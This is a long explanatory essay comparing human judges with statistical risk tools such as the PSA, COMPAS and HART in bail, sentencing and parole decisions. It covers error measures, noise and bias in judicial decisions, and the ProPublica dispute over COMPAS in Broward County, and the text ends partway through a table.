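# Human and machine judgement in decisions about liberty and punishment, and which deserves more trust

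## What is being compared, and what it means to trust a judge or a machine

Criminal justice systems can take away a person's liberty at several points, and each time somebody has to judge that person on incomplete information. Before trial, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home on bail or waits in jail. A judge or jury decides whether the evidence proves guilt, and a judge then sets the sentence. Years later, a parole board may decide whether the prisoner can leave early. Prisons have used statistical methods to inform such decisions since the early 1980s (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, 2018). Courts, police forces and probation services have since adopted risk scores, evidential software and, more recently, language models. Risk scores are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court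 date. Researchers have written extensively about whether the people or the machines deserve more trust.

The decisions differ in what counts as getting them right. In the simplest case, bail, the judge has to predict whether the person will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. If the judge releases them, the outcome is known within months. Parole is much the same. A sentence also has to reflect what the crime deserves and whether punishment will deter others, and no later event shows that five years was the correct number. Guilt is a fact about the past, but courts hold trials because they have no independent way of checking it. So most of the research concerns risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of that research, focuses on risk assessment because a missed court date or a new offence gives a comparatively clear benchmark.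 A finding about bail therefore doesn't automatically apply to guilt.

### Four kinds of machine

"Device" here means any machine whose output counts in a decision, which covers some very different objects.

The simplest of these tools is a points-based checklist. An official looks up a few facts about the defendant, gives each one its points and adds them up. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, has nine factors, including the defendant's age at arrest and whether another charge was pending. It gives separate scores for missing court, for a new crime and for a new violent crime. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then checked the result on another 500,000 cases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). The points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard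 method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so they are easy to add. COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the best-known controversy over racial bias, has little documentation, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is similarly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in use around the world are of this older statistical type, although the term "AI" may suggest something newer.

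A machine-learned score comes from a program that searches many past cases for the combination of facts that best predicts the outcome. An early example, which Scantamburlo and colleagues analyse in detail, is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), launched by Durham police in England in 2017 to advise custody officers. Its developers used 104,000 past custody events, each described by 34 facts. The program built 509 decision trees, each from a different random portion of this data. A decision tree is a chain of if-then tests (is the suspect under 19? any earlier violent offence?) that ends in a category. Each tree's category counts as one vote, and the category with the most votes becomes the forecast. This calculation has too many steps for anyone to redo by hand. Such systems are rare in bail, sentencing and parole, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one, used by the Pennsylvania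 parole board. They suspect that with so few and such simple inputs, machine learning can add little to simpler methods.

Measuring devices and evidential software provide evidence about whether someone is guilty. A breath tester measures the alcohol in a driver's breath. ShotSpotter classifies a noise as a gunshot, and Cybercheck produces digital forensic evidence. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* lists both among the tools of American law enforcement and adds that Chicago dropped ShotSpotter after false positives. These machines produce evidence about something that has already happened, so the error to worry about is a false statement of fact.

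Finally, there are language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write answers to written requests. So far, courts use them mostly for office work. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, surveyed 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, and 112 replied (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). Over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026). Most judges didn't reply, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to, so the 60% could well be too high. In England and Wales, judges have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant,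 2026), a review of civil, family and administrative justice, describes a tax tribunal judge who used it to summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluation personally.

All four kinds are in use in 2026, though nobody has a full count. American courts use COMPAS and the PSA. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Justice Department's 2025 inventory of its AI systems includes PATTERN, a reoffending score for federal prisoners. The Dutch probation service adopted the risk score OxRec in 2018. By February 2026 it had paused the tool for repairs, and the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security wanted it back in use once it was repaired.

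### Who has the last word

In criminal cases, a person normally makes the final decision. The PSA's scores feed into a recommendation about release conditions, which judges can disregard if they find it too strict or too lax (Chohlas-Wood, *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*). *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) interprets the available research as showing that judges often treat such recommendations as advice, and urges that an algorithm alone should never determine guilt, a sentence or a criminal charge.

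Louisiana is an exception. Under a 2024 law, its parole board can consider only prisoners with a low computerised risk score. ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the change with Verite News, found no other state that uses risk scores to bar people from parole automatically. It reported in April 2025 that the score, called TIGER, is based on facts a prisoner cannot change and leaves out any effort at rehabilitation. The score alone can rule out parole, but the board still decides whether to release a prisoner who qualifies for a hearing.

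A judge who has the final say but signs whatever the software recommends also has little more than formal control. This is the worry behind research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

### What the error figures mean

Arguments about risk scores depend on a few measures, and an example with made-up numbers makes them easier to follow. Suppose a court releases 100 defendants, each with a risk score, and follows them all until trial.

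| Risk score | Defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 30%. The score is also *calibrated*, because one in ten people with a score of 10% reoffended, and the reoffending rates in the other two rows also match their labels.

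But a judge must either detain a person or release them, so somebody has to decide what score counts as high risk. If the line is at 60%, the tool classes 20 people as high risk, of whom 12 reoffended. The other eight are *false positives*, and the *false positive rate* is their share of the 70 people who didn't reoffend, or about 11%. Another 18 people scored below the line but reoffended. These are *false negatives*, and they make up 60% of the 30 reoffenders. If the line moves down to 30%, the false negatives fall to 3, but the false positives rise to 43, or 61% of those who didn't reoffend. Statistics can't determine where the line belongs, because that depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. HART's developers made this choice before they built the model, with senior police officers involved. They set it to produce about two "cautious"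 errors for each "dangerous" one.

Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is less useful than it sounds. The tool classifies 74 people correctly with the line at 60% and 54 with the line at 30%. A rule that declared everybody safe would classify 70 correctly without any information about them.

To compare tools without first agreeing on where to draw the line, researchers use the *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"). It measures how often a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who didn't, across all possible pairs, with ties counted as half. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The reoffender's score was higher in 1,149, equal in 702 and lower in 249. That gives 1,500 out of 2,100, an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real tools do about this well. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi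 cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

AUC and calibration measure different things. Relabelling the three rows 20%, 60% and 90% would leave the AUC at 0.71, because the order of the defendants wouldn't change, but every score would then exaggerate the danger. Giving all 100 people a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart, with an AUC of 0.5. Very few validation studies report calibration, even though a judge who reads "60%" on a form needs that figure to be calibrated.

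The base rate matters more than people expect. If the tool were used in a district where only 10 defendants in 100 reoffend, and its error rates with the line at 60% stayed the same, it would flag 4 of the 10 reoffenders and about 10 of the 90 others. About seven in ten people with the high-risk label would not reoffend, whereas in the first court most people with that label did.

Real data are also messier than the table. "Reoffended" usually means that the person was arrested or convicted again, and many crimes lead to neither. Real courts also detain some people, so no one can observe whether they would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

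### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question "Is the machine better than the judge?" contains at least three questions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: how well the machine predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge working alone, and whether judges decide better when they see its prediction.

In their notation, X is the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. U is what no database holds but a judge may notice, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is distractions, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. The machine's prediction is a function of X alone, f(X). The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), so the judge has more to go on but can also be misled by more. The decision, D, does not follow from the prediction alone, because a judge may weigh deterrence or retribution as well as risk.

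Among the 100 defendants in the earlier example, the tool picks out 20 as high risk and is right about 12 of them, which is a respectable answer to the first question. If Judge A also picks 20 and is right about 14 thanks to U, the tool does worse than A, even though it predicts as well as before. It does better than Judge B, who picks 20 and is right about 9. But giving B the tool would help only if B deferred to it in the right cases. If B accepts the score only when it matches B's own hunch, B will still be right about 9, and the court will have paid for the tool without changing any decisions.

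Conversely, Judge A, who beats the tool, might still gain from seeing its scores if the people it correctly flags include some whom A would have missed. A "no" to the second question therefore doesn't settle the third.

Each question also needs its own kind of study. Researchers can answer the first with records of what happened to people after release, subject to the caveats above. To answer the second, they must estimate what detained people would have done if released, and infer the judge's prediction from a decision that may have had other grounds. To answer the third, they must compare judges who have the tool with judges who don't, ideally by assigning it at random. A vendor who offers a good AUC as proof that courts will make better decisions has answered only the first question.

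### Three senses of impartiality

People want a judge to be impartial as well as accurate. An impartial judge gives no weight to irrelevant features of a person or situation. Researchers measure at least three things under the name "impartiality".

One criterion for trust is whether the decision-maker ignores irrelevant traits. The test is to change the trait, hold everything else fixed and see whether the outcome changes. Anti-discrimination laws typically list these traits, such as race, sex, religion and political opinion. A checklist can pass this test by having no box for race, although other inputs may stand in for it. HART, for instance, used the first part of a suspect's postcode.

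Another is whether the decision-maker *treats like cases alike*. The measure is *noise*, the unwanted scatter in outcomes when similar cases go to different judges, or to the same judge on different days. Any fixed formula does very well on this, since the same inputs always give the same score. That consistency matters, but less than it may seem to, because two defendants who look identical on nine recorded factors may not be alike, and a formula can also be consistently wrong.

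The third is whether *errors fall at equal rates across groups*. Suppose 35 of the 70 harmless defendants in the table belong to group A and 35 to group B, and 6 of the 8 false positives are in A. Then 17% of the harmless defendants in A are labelled high-risk, compared with 6% in B. This is *bias* in the statistical sense, meaning error that runs in one direction on average, and it can arise even in a tool that has no information about group membership.

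These three can conflict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that leaving sex out of a risk score, which seems a clear case of ignoring an irrelevant trait, can lead a tool to overestimate women's risk of reoffending. And when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot in general mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. Anyone who claims that a judge or a tool is "unbiased" should therefore say in which sense.

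### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

People rely on thermometers, and if one reads wrong, its owner has a reason to throw it away but no reason to resent it. Trusting a judge involves more than this, because a judge has taken on duties to the defendant to read the file, keep to the law and give reasons. A judge who neglects these duties wrongs the defendant, who can complain, appeal and demand an explanation. A breath tester has no duties, but its maker, the agency that bought it and the officer who acted on the reading do, so the defendant trusts or distrusts them rather than the device.

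Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that for a decision system to be legitimate, the public needs a rational basis for believing that decision-makers follow the proper principles. People must also be able in practice to question and challenge decision-makers, which the paper describes as exercising distrust. On that view, a very accurate machine could still lack legitimacy if nobody affected by it could find out how it reached its result.

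Trust in a person or a device is well placed when it matches their reliability. A judge who treats every 60% score in the table as a certainty trusts the tool too much, because he or she would be wrong about 8 of the 20 people in that group. Ignoring the score because of those errors would be trusting it too little, unless the judge has something better to go on. Reliability also depends on the task, so the same tool may deserve considerable weight in predicting missed court dates and none in deciding whether a defendant is telling the truth. It is also separate from accountability, since a judge can be fully accountable but badly inconsistent, and a device can be reliable even if nobody is accountable for it.

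Supporters of risk tools, including Chohlas-Wood, argue that even simple ones could make judges' decisions more consistent, more accurate and easier to inspect. Sceptics such as Mystal, in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?* (2026), argue that the way AI is being developed undermines the promise of fairness. Some sceptics add that only a person can answer to the defendant for a mistake.

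## How bias and inconsistency enter human judges' decisions

Courts compare any new tool with the human judge it is meant to help, so it matters how often judges err and in what way. Their errors combine bias and noise, which can be separated with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of error

Suppose four judges sentence the same offender, and the right sentence is 5 years. They give 3, 5, 7 and 9 years. Their average is 6, so as a group they are too harsh by 1 year, which is their bias.

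To measure the noise, take each sentence's distance from the average of 6, which gives −3, −1, 1 and 3. Squaring these stops the minuses from cancelling the pluses, and the squares (9, 1, 1 and 9) average 5. Statisticians call this figure the variance, and it is the noise squared. For the total error, do the same with the distances from the right answer, which are −2, 0, 2 and 4. Their squares average 6, the *mean squared error*. The three figures fit together:

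mean squared error = bias² + noise², or 6 = 1 + 5.

This holds for any set of numbers. Each judge's error is the group's bias plus that judge's own distance from the group average. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the distance squared and twice the product of the two. Distances from an average add up to zero, so the product term disappears when we average over the judges.

In this example, noise accounts for most of the error. If every judge cut their sentence by a year, the bias would vanish but the error would only fall from 6 to 5. If all four agreed on 6 years, the error would fall to 1, even though every sentence would still be too long. Scattered errors don't cancel out, because an offender who gets 9 years is not helped by someone else getting 3. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said the intuition that they do cancel out is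 very hard to get past.

The formula treats a sentence two years too long as exactly as bad as one two years too short, which not everyone will accept. It also requires a correct sentence to compare against, and nobody has one. Researchers can still measure noise in sentencing without one, because the variance of 3, 5, 7 and 9 is 5 whatever the offender deserved.

Sunstein, who worked on the subject with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, divides noise further into three kinds. *Level noise* means that some judges are tougher than others overall. *Pattern noise* means that judges are tough on different things, so one may be harsh on car theft and another on financial crime. *Occasion noise* means that the same judge decides differently on different days. He reported that pattern noise is usually the largest. A prejudice that only one judge holds also shows up as noise across the court, because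 it doesn't shift the other judges' decisions in the same direction.

### How much judges disagree

The most direct test of judges' consistency is to give many of them the same case. Horan's *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* describes a 1974 study of 50 judges in which sentences ranged from one year to 10 for one heroin dealer and from five years to 18 for one bank robber.

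The first national survey of American federal judges followed a few years later. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 judges and analysed the sentences that 208 of them gave in sixteen invented cases. Each case was a robbery or a fraud, described by seven facts such as the offender's age, record and role. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' general severity for 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly between the judge and the type of case, which is roughly what Sunstein calls pattern noise. The largest interaction arose because judges disagreed about how serious robbery is compared with fraud.

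Some of this was disagreement about what punishment is for. In one case, a young man with no record had pleaded guilty after acting as an accomplice in a bank robbery in which a victim was seriously hurt. Of the 101 judges who named their main goal in that case, 39% wanted to deter others, 25% to rehabilitate him and 8% to keep him off the streets. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him the shortest. I doubt "error" is the right word for all of that, but the offender's sentence still depends on what his judge thinks punishment is for.

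The cases in Clancy and colleagues' study contained only seven facts each, far less than a real case file, and they warned against reading their figures as measurements of real sentences. A Polish study, *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025), addresses much of this concern. It used an exam for future judges in which 232 candidates had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant from a file of over 100 pages. Their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Inattention can't explain the spread, though experienced judges might agree more than these candidates, who were at the start of their careers.

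Real courts rarely give two judges the same case, but many assign cases at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge gets about the same mix. If one judge still imprisons far more people than a colleague in the same court, the difference must come from the judges.

Asylum courts show the widest gaps between judges. Asylum is not a criminal matter, but a refusal can send someone back to prison or death. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from the nonpartisan data project TRAC, gives rates from 4.8% to 97.1% among San Francisco's judges. These are raw rates, and part of the range may arise because some judges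 hear more detained applicants or more people without lawyers. The Miami comparison at least holds nationality constant.

Since then the asylum courts have become more uniform. By June 2026 judges were denying 94% of claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The government had replaced much of the bench, but judges who stayed also denied more claims. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters raised their denial rates, by 33 percentage points on average. Policy and caseloads changed over the same years, so the increase doesn't only reflect a change in the judges' attitudes. There is little room for noise when nearly every judge denies nearly every claim, but the formula above gives no reason to think that the total error has fallen.

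Comparing averages also misses pattern noise, since two judges who each jail 40% of defendants may jail different people. A researcher at BI Norwegian Business School (2026) looked for this noise in panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case. The usual assumption that the stricter of two judges is stricter in every case failed up to 50% of the time.

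### Racial discrimination in bail

Random assignment can reveal bias as well as noise. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 white defendants, and 9 of them are rearrested. A lenient judge with the same mix of cases releases 70, and 13 are rearrested. The ten extra releases led to four extra arrests, so white defendants on the borderline have about a 40% risk of rearrest. Suppose the same comparison for Black defendants gives ten extra releases and two extra arrests, a borderline risk of 20%. These judges apply a double standard, accepting a 40% risk from white defendants but only 20% from Black defendants.

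Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this idea to 162,836 cases in Philadelphia and 93,417 in Miami. Among borderline defendants, white defendants were 22.2 to 23.1 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rearrested before their case ended. Comparing all released defendants would have hidden this gap, because that average includes many people whom any judge would have released, and in it Black defendants were rearrested 1.9 points more often.

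The researchers think inaccurate stereotypes explain the bias better than hostility does. Both Black and white judges showed it, and it was weaker among full-time and more experienced judges. Black defendants were also over-represented among the few people at very high risk, so a judge working quickly might overestimate how dangerous the whole group is.

The estimate of a 22-point gap assumes that, among defendants of the same race, a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. Checks in the paper supported this assumption, but the panel findings from Norway, Brazil and the United States are a reason to treat the gap's exact size with caution. The estimate could also be too low. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, rearrest figures exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose.

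A second estimate, made by a different method, comes from New York City, where judges also receive cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone, and their cases give a good idea of how the whole pool of defendants would behave if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used such differences between judges to estimate the average risk of each racial group, including the people whom judges detained. They found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates would remain between white and Black defendants of equal risk.

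Some racial discrimination by judges is what economists call *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge acts not from prejudice or false beliefs but by using race, or something that goes with it, as an accurate clue to risk. In a 2020 working paper, Arnold and colleagues trace this part to a higher average risk among Black defendants and to less precise signals about each one. Statistical discrimination still harms Black defendants who would have behaved well.

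The evidence on sentencing is weaker, because nobody can observe whether a sentence was right. In *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023), the US Sentencing Commission compared federal sentences from the fiscal years 2017 to 2021, allowing for the offence, criminal history and other recorded factors. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's. Much of the racial gap arose in the choice between prison and probation. Among men sent to prison, the gap was 4.7% for Black men and 1.9% for Hispanic men. Prosecutors' charging decisions and unrecorded differences between cases could explain some of these gaps, so the figures don't measure judges' bias in the way the bail studies do.

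### Anchors, previous cases and single cues

The best known of the mental habits that psychologists link to such errors is *anchoring*, the pull of a number that a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked 52 German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. Each first threw a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Those who threw a 3 gave sentences of about 5 months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about 8.

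The case was hypothetical, and real judges don't roll dice to set sentences. But they do see numbers they have more reason to consider, such as the prosecutor's demand, a statutory maximum or a proposed bail amount. If a number that people know is random can change a sentence by half, these numbers probably influence decisions more than their merits justify.

The previous case can also influence a judge's decision. Asylum judges behave a little like gamblers who expect red after a run of black, according to Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that a judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse the next applicant. This effect is far smaller than the gap between Miami's judges, but it means that some people are refused because the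 applicant before them succeeded. The Psyche article also describes French research in which courts with lay jurors gave longer sentences the day after national television had broadcast crime stories.

A busy judge may also consider much less of the case than the law requires. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to weigh the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record, ties to the community and other factors. In one court, though, Dhami could predict 92% of the decisions by checking in turn whether the prosecution had opposed unconditional bail, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. A yes to any of them predicted a restrictive decision. A similar model predicted 85% of decisions in the other court.

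This looks like passing the buck, and Dhami interpreted it that way. The evidence doesn't quite prove it, since prosecutors read the file too, and a magistrate who weighed everything carefully might usually agree with them. But if magistrates do rely on these cues, three apparently separate checks on a defendant's detention may amount to a single decision made by a police officer on the first night.

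### The parole board and its meal breaks

The most famous study of irrelevant influences on judges is one of the least reliable. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time. The rate then fell steadily to almost zero and returned to about 65% after the break.

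The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the gravity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonment and access to a rehabilitation programme. They suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is. They did not measure tiredness or hunger, and could not tell whether the food or the rest made the difference.

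All this depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, asked people who worked in the system and learned that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Even a judge who never tired would therefore seem to get harsher towards each break. The original authors replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation.

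Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, found another possible explanation for the same pattern. Favourable rulings took about 7 minutes, compared with 5 for refusals. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will therefore end their sessions with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue.

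The size of the effect is another reason to doubt it. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, pointed out that psychology almost never finds effects this large. If missing a snack could cut favourable rulings from 65% to nearly zero, surgeons, drivers and teachers would perform so badly before lunch every day that we would all have noticed.

It is still true that in those boards, the last cases before a break nearly always failed. Fatigue could have had a modest effect, but the data can't separate it from the way the boards arranged their day, because nobody had put the cases in random order. The study therefore shouldn't count in a comparison between judges and machines. The bail and asylum studies are much better evidence against judges.

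### What the checks on judges catch

The oldest safeguard against biased judges is *recusal*, in which a judge with a personal stake in a case steps aside. Recusal deals with visible ties to a case, and in American courts the judge in question often decides first whether to step aside. As a district attorney, Ronald Castille approved the request for a death sentence against Terrance Williams. Decades later, when the case reached the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, Castille was chief justice and refused to step aside. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that he should have. Judges are also bad at recognizing their own prejudice. When Rachlinski and colleagues (2009) asked 36 judges at a conference to rate how well they avoided racial prejudice, 35 placed themselves in the better half of the group.

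Having to write reasons forces a judge to find a legal justification and gives the defendant something to challenge, but it doesn't seem to produce agreement. All of Uhl and Pickett's 232 candidates justified their sentences at length, and the sentences still ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. There was no comparison group, so the candidates might have disagreed even more without having to write reasons. But when the sentencing range is wide, respectable reasons can evidently be found for sentences at both ends.

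An appeal can correct a mistake of law or an outlandish sentence. Noise is harder to catch, because it is visible only across many cases and an appeal court usually sees one. A sentence of 3 years and a sentence of 7 might each look reasonable on its own. How well appeals work as a check also depends on how much work the appeal body puts in. Asylum seekers won less often after the American immigration appeals board streamlined its procedures to clear a backlog, according to the congressional auditor GAO, although this association doesn't show that the new refusals were wrong.

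Sentencing guidelines are meant to reduce noise by giving judges a narrow range for each combination of offence and record. Congress set up the federal system in 1984, according to Temple University's *Misjudging in Judging*, and the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Before they took effect, the average sentences of two typical federal judges in the same court differed by about 17%. The difference fell to about 11% in the first years under the guidelines, but the gaps widened again after 2005. In Massachusetts the judge's influence on sentence length doubled, and Temple University reports that disparities between otherwise similar Black and white defendants also grew. In a later comparison of 159 federal courthouses, TRAC found that in half of them the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more.

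Binding rules reduce inconsistency, but they also make every judge apply whatever bias the rules contain. Until 2010, federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and the sentencing guidelines adopted the same ratio. Most of the people sentenced for crack were Black.

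## How bias enters a risk score

Like the crack cocaine rule, a risk score spreads any unfairness in its formula to every courtroom that uses it. Its developers have to choose what to predict, which facts to use, how many points each fact is worth and which totals to call high risk. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that such tools fail to provide objectivity because they require people to use discretion at so many points.

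### Choosing the outcome and the facts

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so the builders of risk scores use arrests instead. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest. It counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so a forgiving judge can keep one out of the data. Northpointe (now equivant), which developed COMPAS, also used arrests when it tested the tool in 2009.

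Arrests are an incomplete record of crime. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared (roughly, solved) 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

Next, the builders choose the facts. The PSA's nine are:

- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
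- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed hearings in the past two years
- older missed hearings
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

Officials answer the questions in the Public Safety Assessment from the adult criminal record, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that the tool does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

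Apart from age, most of these facts record what police, prosecutors and earlier judges did as well as what the defendant did. If bias explains part of the racial gap in who gets prison instead of probation, that bias carries into the PSA score, because an earlier prison sentence raises the score for a new arrest. Age isn't neutral between groups either, because Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, and so get points for youth more often.

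ProPublica reported that COMPAS draws on a questionnaire of 137 questions. The company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists history of drug abuse, employment status and time in the current neighbourhood among the inputs to the COMPAS scale used before trial. Being out of work or new to an area may well predict arrest, but neither is an offence, and both probably raise the scores of poor people more than those of others.

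### Setting the weights and the cut-offs

The PSA's builders gave each fact points according to how strongly it was related to the outcome. *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, lists these points. In the score for a new arrest, being under 23 adds 2 points, a pending charge adds 3, and an earlier misdemeanour or felony conviction adds 1 each. So a 22-year-old with no convictions who is awaiting trial on another charge gets 5 points, while a 40-year-old with one misdemeanour and one felony conviction, but no jail sentence or missed hearings, gets 2. The 22-year-old may be innocent of the other charge, but it still adds 3 points because people with pending charges had more new arrests.

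COMPAS also adds up weighted facts. According to Stanford Law School, its weights come from survival analysis, which models how long people go before an event such as an arrest. The developers then applied *shrinkage*, which pulls the weights towards zero so that they don't fit the quirks of one sample too closely. Both procedures fit the weights to the recorded outcomes without checking for fairness. If the police record one group's offences more fully, any fact that is common in that group will look like a better predictor than it is.

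One set of weights can also fit some people badly. In Broward County, Florida, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

The last step is to turn the total into a category. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a COMPAS score, from 1 to 10, is a rank within a comparison group, called the norm group. Someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of that group and riskier than 30%. The score is not a probability, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores from 1 to 4 are typically labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

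Each agency chooses its own norm group, and the choice can change a person's risk label. A man whose answers put him in the eighth decile of a group of probationers might be in the fifth decile of a group of prisoners, which would move him from high to medium risk with the same record. In Wisconsin, where Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing in *State v. Loomis*, officials had relied on Northpointe's general norm group. A draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, set out to choose a better one from the state's own assessments.

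The PSA converts its points into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each local court system writes its own table matching these results to release conditions. Two neighbouring counties can therefore give the same defendant the same scores but impose different conditions.

A defence lawyer can at least follow these steps for the PSA. The points are public, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tell courts to report the answer for each factor and all three results. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret. Publishing a formula lets outsiders look for bias, although it doesn't remove any.

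### The dispute over Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, made COMPAS famous. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who, with a friend, picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, tried to ride them and dropped them when a woman shouted. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS scored her 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

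Two cases can't show racial bias, because any imperfect tool will rank some pairs of defendants in the wrong order. Borden's age probably explains part of her score. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", after allowing for their records.

To look for racial bias, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and about 4% of the matches were wrong in a random check of 400 cases. They then calculated the scores' error rates for the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They counted new arrests as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and a few other minor matters, and treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

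| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

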